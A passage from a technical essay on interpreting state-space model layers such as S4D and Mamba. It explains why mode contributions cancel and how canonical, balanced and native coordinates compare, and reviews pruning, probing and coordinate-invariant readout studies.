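Overlap makes it hard to assign an effect to a single mode. If sixteen tanks with leak rates 1 to 16 are connected in series, the meter can be calibrated so that the response to a unit pulse is q(1 − q)¹⁵, where q = e^(−t). Expanding this gives the sixteen modes of S4D-Real, with output weights that start at 1, −15 and 105, reach −6435 and 6435 in the middle, and end at −1. As with the two nearly equal tanks, large contributions cancel to leave a small output. With white noise as input, the contribution of the mode at −8 has a standard deviation of about 1,600, compared with 0.032 for the whole output.

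Setting that mode to zero throughout makes the output about 50,000 times larger than normal, because the mode no longer cancels the contributions of the others. Every mode in this layer looks indispensable by the same test, since removing even the least influential one, at −16, causes an error more than five times the size of the normal output.

If we instead remove the mode at −8 and refit the other fifteen output weights, the remaining error is 0.001% of the output, so the layer hardly needs this mode. The layer failed completely in the zeroing experiment because the present weights rely on the mode. Refitting lets the other weights adjust, so it measures whether the mode contributes anything that the other modes can't.

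The weights are also poorly determined by the layer's behaviour. Adding 1/6435 of the pattern 1, −15, 105, … to the output weights of any layer with these poles changes the weight of the mode at −8 by 1. The weight could go from 0.5 to −0.5, for example, while the output under white noise would change by only 0.000005. Two training runs could therefore end with opposite signs for this mode's weight and compute practically the same function.

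Trained layers are unlikely to reach weights in the thousands, because training starts with output weights around 1. But modes with modest weights can still largely cancel each other. If the modes at −15 and −16 have weights 1 and −1, each mode's contribution is 22 times as large as the sum of the two contributions.

Probing has the same problem. If a linear readout recovers the researcher's open-quotation signal from the mode at −15, it will probably recover it from the mode at −16 too. This doesn't necessarily mean the layer stores the signal twice, and deleting it from one mode leaves it readable in the other.

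### Behaviours that require cancellation

A layer of real decays can match some simple responses only with exponentially many modes or exponentially large weights. *Provable Benefits of Complex Parameterizations for Structured State Space Models* (Ran-Milo, Lumbroso and colleagues, 2024) proves this for delaying the input, for a basic oscillation and, with high probability, for a random impulse response. The proof uses repeated differences between successive values of the response, which become exponentially small for a smooth decay but not for a delay or an oscillation.

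If a layer with 128 real modes must delay its input by 63 steps, with a total error of at most 0.011 over 128 steps, then by their bound at least one mode needs a product bc above 10¹⁴ in magnitude. They also bound the chance that a layer stays within its error tolerance after rounding. For this layer in single precision, that chance is less than one in a billion.

Complex modes avoid the problem. If the poles are spaced evenly around a circle just inside the unit circle, the same layer can produce the delay exactly over those 128 steps with small weights. Even spacing in frequency also keeps the modes of S4D-Lin distinct.

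Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained layers of 1,024 real modes to match 32 steps of a response. In the best of five runs with Adam, the error was still 77% of that of a layer that always outputs zero for the delay, and 81% for the oscillation. Complex layers learned close approximations. The theory requires products bc of about 1,000 for the oscillation but, at this size, only 0.35 for the delay, so the bound alone does not explain the failure on the delay. The theory covers only layers with constant matrices. In the team's experiments with selective layers, complex modes helped on some tasks, and real modes did equally well or better on others.

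### Transient growth and pseudospectra

When A is non-normal, meaning that no rotation of the coordinates can make it diagonal, the state can also grow before it decays even if every pole has a negative real part. This is called transient growth. For example, measuring the second of the two tanks in series in units a twentieth as large gives A = [−1 0; 20 −2]. Both poles are negative, but from the starting state (1, 0) the length of the state grows to about 5 before it decays. In modal coordinates the state only shrinks, but the output weights are 20 and −20, so the modes' contributions cancel at first and then decay at different rates. The output rises from 0 to 5 in both coordinate systems.

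Non-normality makes transient growth possible but does not guarantee it. In Legendre coordinates, a HiPPO-LegS state without input always shrinks, because the symmetric part of A is −½I − ½BBᵀ.

The ε-pseudospectrum of a matrix A is the set of all eigenvalues of A + E, where E is any matrix of size less than ε, so it shows how far a small change to A can move its eigenvalues. Trefethen and Embree's book *Spectra and Pseudospectra* (2005) is the standard account. For a normal matrix, this set consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. For a non-normal matrix, it can be much larger. In the example above, changing the zero in A to 0.1 moves the pole at −1 to 0, so the effect of the starting state no longer dies out. If a point with positive real part α belongs to the ε-pseudospectrum, some starting state must grow by a factor of at least α/ε. Yu and colleagues base their perturb-then-diagonalize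 method on this theory.

However, pseudospectra also depend on the choice of coordinates, because the size of E does. Only rotations and reflections leave them unchanged. In modal coordinates the rescaled tanks have A = diag(−1, −2), and their pseudospectra are again small discs. A pseudospectrum therefore describes how sensitive a layer is to errors in the matrix it actually stores.

### Memory that the eigenvalues do not show

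Neuroscientists studying short-term memory have found networks whose eigenvalues poorly predict how long they retain an input. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, analysed linear networks in which every neuron receives noise. They measured how much of the signal-to-noise ratio of a past input survives in the present state, and summed this over all past times.

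For one neuron that keeps a fraction α of its activity per step, the surviving share after k steps is α²ᵏ(1 − α²), which sums to 1 over all steps for every α. Slower forgetting spreads the same total over a longer time. Provably, every normal network has a total of exactly 1, however many neurons it has, while a non-normal network of N neurons can reach at most N. Reaching that limit requires a hidden feedforward structure, in which activity grows as it passes along a chain.

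The simplest such network is a chain of N neurons in which each neuron passes its activity to the next, multiplied by a gain. In lecture slides, Ganguli gives totals that stay constant as N increases if the gain is below 1, grow like log N if it is 1, and grow in proportion to N if it is above 1. For 100 neurons, gains of 0.5, 1 and 2 give totals of 1.3, 5.2 and 75. The eigenvalues are all zero in each case, so they can't be used to tell the networks apart. Ganguli and colleagues show that the total cannot exceed √N if the neurons saturate.

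A diagonal state-space layer is a normal network in this sense. But computers add very little noise to its computation, so the limit of 1 hardly restricts it in practice.

Goldman's *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) shows that such chains can maintain activity without positive feedback, and that some recurrent networks work this way too. For example, in a series of 100 tanks, each with a leak rate of 1 and draining entirely into the next, the total content stays almost constant until the water reaches the last tank. After 70 seconds, more than 99% of a unit pulse remains, even though every eigenvalue is −1, which suggests a memory of about one second. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) contrast such models with attractor models, which hold a memory in one stable pattern of activity.

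### Orthogonal coordinates and what they cost

One way to avoid badly conditioned eigenvectors is to allow only unitary changes of coordinates. Every square matrix A, even one that cannot be diagonalized, has a Schur form A = UTU*, where U is unitary and T is triangular with the eigenvalues of A on its diagonal. Because U is unitary, its condition number is always 1.

But the coordinates depend on the order of the eigenvalues. The series description of the two tanks, [−1 0; 1 −2], is already in Schur form, written here with T lower triangular. Putting −2 first gives [−2 0; 1 −1] and changes the coordinates to (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. In both orders, the first coordinate evolves by itself and drives the second.

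For a diagonal layer the Schur form changes nothing, because A is already triangular. The overlap comes from the way one input drives all the modes, so removing it requires coordinates that are uncorrelated under white noise. The Takenaka–Malmquist basis provides them for any list of stable poles. Its k-th coordinate filters the input by

√(−2 Re λₖ)/(s − λₖ) · ∏ (s + λⱼ*)/(s − λⱼ),

where the product runs over the poles that come before λₖ. Each factor in the product changes the phase of a sine wave but not its amplitude. The result is the same as taking the modes one at a time and subtracting from each the part that the earlier ones predict.

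Two special cases are the Laguerre basis, which repeats one real pole, and the Kautz basis, which repeats one complex-conjugate pair. Repeating a pole or pair removes the need to choose a pole order, but such a basis can only approximate a layer whose poles are all different.

For the tanks, taking −1 first gives coordinates with the impulse responses √2e⁻ᵗ and 6e⁻²ᵗ − 4e⁻ᵗ. The matrices are

A = [−1 0; −2.83 −2],  B = [1.41; 2],

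and under white noise both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0. Legendre coordinates belong to the same family, since HiPPO-LegS is the Takenaka–Malmquist system for the poles −½, −1½, −2½, … with an extra decay rate of ½ added to every pole.

Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, their contributions to the output's variance add up without cancelling. But the division still depends on the order of the poles, because the first coordinate is assigned all the variance that the two modes share. For example, if the output is the content of the first tank, it consists of the slow mode alone. The coordinate with the pole −1 accounts for all of the variance when it comes first, but when the pole −2 comes first, its coordinate accounts for 89%, even though the output contains none of the fast mode.

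The coordinates also no longer evolve independently. Setting the first to zero changes how the second evolves afterward, because the entry −2.83 links them, but setting the second to zero does not affect the first. With many poles, each coordinate can affect all those after it.

Converting the stored modes of a 16-state S4D-Real layer to these coordinates would magnify their rounding errors, because the conversion recovers small differences between nearly identical signals. A researcher can avoid this by running the triangular recurrence on the same input from the start, if the layer's input weights are constant.

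## What do trained networks show when their states are read in different coordinates?

A change of coordinates helps an interpreter only if the new coordinates are easier to understand than the old ones. Researchers can check this in small networks trained on tasks with known solutions by comparing the coordinates with the quantities a sensible program would store. Large language models have no such program for comparison, so researchers have mostly measured how much performance drops when they delete coordinates.

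### Programs extracted from small recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained recurrent networks on 62 simple tasks with lists of numbers, such as adding up the last five. They then tried to turn each network automatically into a short Python program. Each network updates its hidden state by hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and computes its output by yᵢ = g(hᵢ), where f and g are small feed-forward networks. For each task they searched for the smallest network that solved it perfectly, but even in these networks the weights looked random.

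This happens because the state enters and leaves f and g through linear maps, which can absorb any invertible change of coordinates, a freedom that state-space layers share. Random starting weights therefore lead to a random member of a family of equivalent networks. Michaud and colleagues apply five steps to pick a simpler member. Below, W is the matrix that carries the state forward, V is the matrix that feeds in the input, and b is a constant.

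1. Whitening mixes and rescales the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and equal in size over the training data. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable, and the next step undoes it.
2. The Jordan step makes W diagonal where it can and uses Jordan blocks elsewhere. It turns each complex pair of eigenvalues into a real 2 × 2 block.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that a Jordan block leaves, such as the matrices [p q; 0 p] for a block of size 2, to make an input enter only one coordinate of the block.
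4. De-biasing finds the part of b that W maps to zero, which can affect the current output but no later state, and moves it into g.
5. Quantization rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer.

The task of adding up the last five numbers shows what the steps can achieve. Without them, the extracted program updates five variables by rules such as b ← b − c − d − e + x + 480 and returns 483 − d. Tracing a single input through these rules reveals that b holds the latest number, plus twice the one before it, plus the three before that, minus 11. With the five steps, the program becomes

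a ← x,  b ← a,  c ← b,  d ← c,  e ← d,

with all five updates made at once, and returns a + b + c + d + e. Both programs give the same outputs, but the second one simply stores the last five numbers.

This example doesn't favour the Jordan form over the other canonical forms. The network is a pure delay line, whose eigenvalues are all zero, so W is a single Jordan block that shifts the stored numbers along. The companion form used in SpaceTime would give the same five variables. They are readable because the task requires only stored inputs.

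The eigenvalues of a trained delay line are only roughly equal, so an exact calculation would split them into separate modes. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues within 0.7 of each other as equal. This tolerance suits these small networks but would be too wide to be useful for most state-space layers. It would merge a mode that keeps 50% of its content per step with one that keeps 99%, although the second retains its content about 70 times as long.

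The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Of those 32, 19 can be solved by a linear recurrence with a constant term, including sums, returning earlier list entries and simulating motion under gravity, so the Jordan step is well justified for them. When f is nonlinear, the method ignores the nonlinearities when computing W, so the Jordan form of W no longer splits the state into parts that evolve independently. The failures came mainly from noise, strong nonlinearity, or networks that stored continuous quantities instead of the whole numbers the method is designed for.

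How much the Jordan step contributed is unknown, because Michaud and colleagues never remove it alone. They report that the five steps sometimes decided whether a program could be found, but they don't say how often, and they show only one task with and without the steps. In 16 of the 62 tasks, a hidden state with a single number was enough, and a 1 × 1 matrix is already in Jordan form.

A later stage of the method also searches for coordinates, by looking for a grid in the recorded hidden states and assigning whole numbers to the grid points. This search can make up for poor coordinates, but its result isn't unique either. If a state stores the whole numbers m and n, the pair m and m + n describes it equally well.

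The experiments also bear on whether training aligns features with native coordinates. The networks were all trained with Adam, and their architecture favours no coordinate system for the state. Michaud and colleagues found that a network storing several integers typically placed them along slanted directions that were not at right angles to each other, so Adam alone did not reliably align these variables with the axes. Adding a small penalty on the absolute values of the weights sometimes did, which made the programs easier to extract. This observation is informal, without counts, and the networks are tiny compared with a language model.

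### Scoring native coordinates one at a time

Mamba-2 usually has 128 state coordinates per head, which take up a lot of memory, so engineers have reason to find out which ones the network needs. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) scores each native coordinate separately. It records the state and the read vector Cₜ on sample text, multiplies the square of the coordinate's value by the square of its entry in Cₜ, and combines the results over tokens and channels. It then deletes the coordinates with the lowest scores.

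Like the product bc for a mode, this score does not depend on the scale of a coordinate, but rotating the coordinates changes it because the score ignores how they act together.

Menezes and Kyrillidis justify this simplification by noting that all coordinates of a head decay by the same factor, so each one evolves independently. But with a shared decay factor, this is true in any coordinates, so it can't be a reason to prefer the native ones. Shang and colleagues, whose method BASS selects balanced directions instead, make the related objection that the vectors used to write and read the state couple the coordinates even though the decay does not.

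The native coordinates differ greatly in how much the network uses them. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, deleting the lower-scoring half raised perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23, while deleting a random half raised it to 17.77. Choosing the half by the size of the weights that write and read each coordinate raised it to 29.34. Menezes and Kyrillidis found many coordinates with small weights that were highly active, which they call phantom states, and others with large weights that did very little. A researcher who uses weight sizes to decide which coordinates to study could easily pick the wrong ones.

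### Balanced directions in Mamba-2

Shang and colleagues compared native coordinates with balanced ones in five trained Mamba-2 models, from 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The Lyapunov equations don't apply to these models because the write vector Bₜ and the read vector Cₜ change at every token, so the researchers estimated the two Gramians by averaging BₜBₜᵀ and CₜCₜᵀ over 4,096 tokens of text. These empirical Gramians leave out the channel inputs xₜ and changes in the decay, and the error bound for balanced truncation does not cover the result.

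The first comparison concerns Hankel energy, the sum of the squared Hankel singular values. The table gives the percentage of this energy that each choice of directions out of 128 keeps. For native coordinates, it uses the best of three rankings.

| Directions kept | Balanced, 130M | Native, 130M | Balanced, 2.7B | Native, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.6 | 42.7 | 86.2 | 31.6 |
| 16 | 93.3 | 54.3 | 91.6 | 46.5 |
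| 32 | 96.6 | 70.0 | 95.6 | 62.0 |

Balanced directions are chosen to keep as much Hankel energy as possible, so they necessarily do better in this comparison, and only the size of the gap is informative. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because the 32 top-ranked native coordinates need not be the best set of 32.

Perplexity is a fairer test because neither method optimizes it directly. These are the average increases over the five models, whose original perplexities range from 10.9 to 25.2.

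| Method | Half the state kept | A quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| Native coordinates, GHOST | 1.6 | 111 |
| Native coordinates, similar score applied by Shang and colleagues | 1.5 | 19.2 |
| Balanced directions, same number in every layer | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Balanced directions, number chosen for each layer | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The difference between 0.3 and 1.6 reflects both the change of coordinates and the allocation of more directions to the layers that need them. With the same number of directions in every layer, the increases are 0.8 for balanced directions and 1.5 for native coordinates, so changing coordinates roughly halves the increase. About four fifths of the 111 figure comes from the 370M model, where GHOST's perplexity rose to 460, so that figure is not typical.

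Much of this gain comes from allowing a rotation, not from balancing specifically. Shang and colleagues also tried the principal components of the write vectors, which don't depend on how the layer reads its state. In the 130M model with half the state kept, these raised perplexity by 7.4%, compared with 7.2% for balanced directions. With a quarter kept, the gap was wider, at 28.6% compared with 25.4%.

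The results also give little reason to interpret individual balanced coordinates. When Shang and colleagues estimated the Gramians from different texts, the retained 64-dimensional subspaces had an overlap of 0.76 to 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). But some retained directions turned by as much as 90 degrees, because many lower-ranked Hankel singular values are nearly equal. Compression works just as well with either set of directions. What balanced coordinate 40 represents could therefore depend on which few pages of text were used for the estimate.

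### Whether Mamba-2's native coordinates are special

Two control experiments by Shang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether SiLU or Adam aligns features with Mamba-2's native coordinates, a question left open in earlier sections.

One measure of alignment is how well the best 64 native coordinates cover the 64-dimensional balanced subspace. It would be 1 if native coordinates spanned the subspace and about 0.55 if the subspace were random. In the trained models it was 0.69 to 0.72, roughly a third of the way from chance to complete alignment. The directions that Mamba-2 writes and reads most strongly are therefore only partly aligned with the native coordinates.

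The other comparison is between keeping a random subset of the native coordinates and keeping a random set of directions. If the native coordinates were arbitrary, both should raise perplexity by about the same amount on average. With half the state kept, perplexity rose as follows.

| Model | 64 random native coordinates | 64 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 130M | 56% | 79% |
| 370M | 57% | 135% |
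| 780M | 77% | about 140,000% |
| 1.3B | 48% | 31% |

Native coordinates did better in three of the four models. This is weak evidence, given the exception and the lack of any reported spread between random draws, but it points the same way as the overlap measurement. Both results could also arise because some native coordinates are much more active than others, even if none represents a recognisable feature. Neither experiment separates the effect of SiLU from that of Adam.

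### The direction with the most energy

In trained Mamba-2 models, a single direction carries 87% to 93% of the state's energy in the median head, depending on the model. A researcher who ran principal component analysis on the stored states would find this direction first and might expect it to hold the most important content.

Shang and colleagues found instead that it resembles a bias, an offset that hardly depends on the text. It points close to the direction of the average write vector, with a median cosine similarity between 0.88 and 0.95. Such a direction can grow because the recurrence adds up many write vectors, each of which is the average plus a deviation that depends on the token. The average part always falls along the same direction, while the deviations scatter over many others.

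Shang and colleagues hid a five-digit number in a 512-token passage and tested whether models could reproduce it. When the models kept a quarter of their state, with the same number of balanced directions in every layer, they retained about 5% of their original accuracy on average. Choosing how many directions to keep in each layer, with the same total, raised this to 77%.

In the 130M model, this ability depends mainly on three of the 24 layers. Their Hankel singular values fall off unusually slowly, so truncating every layer equally removes many directions that these three use. Two ways of dividing the same budget across layers gave perplexities within 2% of each other (29.20 and 28.67), but the model recovered the number in 8% of cases with the first and 52% with the second. Low perplexity after compression therefore does not show that the remaining directions hold everything a researcher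 cares about. None of these tests shows what a single direction represents.

### Nearly identical states and the choice of probe

A shared offset can also make a probe's results misleading. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal state to find out what information the state contains. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tested whether the final state of a 130M-parameter Mamba model could serve as a summary of a sentence. They kept the model fixed and trained a small neural network on the state.

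When trained to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not, and repeated runs gave the same score of zero. But a probe on the same kind of state classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% when it received the average of the model's outputs. The sentiment result comes from a single run, but it shows that the final state contains some usable information.

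Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the similarity of the states, arguing that the probe receives a practically constant input. The average cosine similarity between the states for two sentences was 0.9999, so the part that differs between sentences is only about 1% as long as the shared part. But single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, more than enough to represent a 1% difference, and a linear probe can cancel the shared part with its constant term and put large weights on the rest.

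The probe's design may have prevented this. It begins with layer normalization, which rescales each state vector separately and so leaves the pattern that all the vectors share. Standardizing each entry across sentences would have removed that pattern. Training also lasted only ten passes through the data and used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the probe.

The experiment provides even less evidence about individual coordinates, because Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 state coordinates of each channel before probing. The scale of each Mamba-1 coordinate is arbitrary, so this average is one arbitrary combination of the 16, and the probe could have missed information that other combinations contain.

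A linear probe on the complete state gives the same result in any coordinates if its weights are not penalized, because the weights can compensate for the change.

Penalizing the weights changes this. Ridge regression, the most common way to do so, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the prediction error. A change of coordinates T turns the weights w into wT⁻¹, so the penalty for the same predictions is λ‖wT⁻¹‖² instead of λ‖w‖². The two are equal for all w only if T is a rotation or a reflection.

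Suppose a probe has to recover the content of the first tank from a stored reading of it. If the reading has variance v, ridge regression returns the true value multiplied by

v/(v + λ).

Under white noise the variance is 0.5, so with λ = 0.05 the probe recovers 91% of the signal's amplitude. If we measure the same tank in units ten times as large, the variance drops to 0.005 and the probe recovers only 9%. Both states contain the same information, but a researcher might conclude that the second hardly contains the signal.

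Stopping gradient descent early also makes a probe rely less on directions with small variance, because gradient descent learns them last. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours probes that use few coordinates, so its effect changes even when the coordinates are only rotated. Applied in the native coordinates, this penalty can make them look meaningful simply because it favours probes that use few of them.

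Whitening the states before fitting a ridge probe removes the dependence on coordinates, because two whitened versions of the same states differ only by a rotation or a reflection, which doesn't change the ridge penalty. But whitening also amplifies directions that contain almost nothing but rounding errors, so in practice the researcher has to discard the directions with the smallest variance.

### Reading what no change of coordinates alters

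Another option is to examine quantities that are the same in every coordinate system, which avoids having to choose one. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) does this for associative recall, a task in which a model reads pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and must answer 3 when it later sees B.

One study used a single Mamba layer with the gate, nonlinearities and decay removed. The layer's short filter combines each token with the previous one, so when the layer reads the value 3, it also has access to the key B before it. It can then add the product of a value vector and a key vector to its state. When B appears again, it produces a read vector that resembles the stored key vector and retrieves the value.

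When Koren and colleagues looked at the state of a trained layer directly, the numbers appeared random. They then multiplied the state H by two matrices computed from the layer's own weights. The columns of one matrix, R, are the read vectors that each possible query token would produce. The other, S, converts the layer's output into a score for each possible answer. The product

SHR

is a table with a column for every query and a row for every answer. In the trained layer, its large entries appeared where the text had stated a fact.

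This table doesn't depend on the state coordinates, because a change from H to HM also changes R to M⁻¹R. For example, suppose a state of two numbers, (3, 7), stores 3 under key A and 7 under key B, with read vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees can turn the state into (7.07, 2.83). Neither number is a stored value, but the read vectors become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which still return 3 and 7.

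Koren and colleagues used the same principle to test their account of how the layer works. Even if the trained layer used exactly the mechanism they proposed, its individual weights would probably differ from theirs, because so many equivalent sets of weights exist. They therefore compared only products of weights in which the choice of coordinates cancels. One product describes how strongly each stored key matches each query, and another describes how stored tokens affect the output. In both products, the entries that the theory predicted to be zero were close to zero, but the other entries had a more complicated pattern than predicted.

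Their results also show why single coordinates can be the wrong unit of analysis for this task. With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, half of them keys, a layer needs 512 coordinates to give every key its own. But their formula predicts more than 99.9% accuracy at recalling one of 16 facts with an embedding size and a state size of 64. The layer can achieve this by storing keys along overlapping directions and tolerating a little interference between them. Since there are more keys than coordinates, no rotation of the state can give each key its own coordinate.

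This approach has two limits. The table contains only what the layer's own read vectors can retrieve, so retraining the read weights would change the table even if the stored state stayed the same. The state of a full Mamba model is also harder to translate into tokens, because deeper layers receive nonlinear mixtures of many earlier tokens. Koren and colleagues found that the accuracy of the full single-layer model follows a similar formula after they adjusted a constant, but they read out the table only for the simplified layer. One could apply the idea to a language model by replacing the computed read vectors with ones recorded on real text.

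### Studies of single modes

Very few studies have examined individual modes in trained layers. Shang and colleagues cite one, Bhattacharya's *An exact instrument for state usage in selective state-space models* (2026), which measures how much Mamba-1 uses its modes on a given input. Such measurements can show when a mode is active, but even a very active mode may be replaceable, like the mode at −8 in the chain of sixteen tanks.

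None of these studies compares modal, balanced and native coordinates of the same trained network to see which people can interpret best. For many layers, the comparison would involve only two alternatives, because S4D, S5, LRU and Mamba-1 already store their states in modal coordinates, and in a Mamba-2 head every coordinate system is modal.
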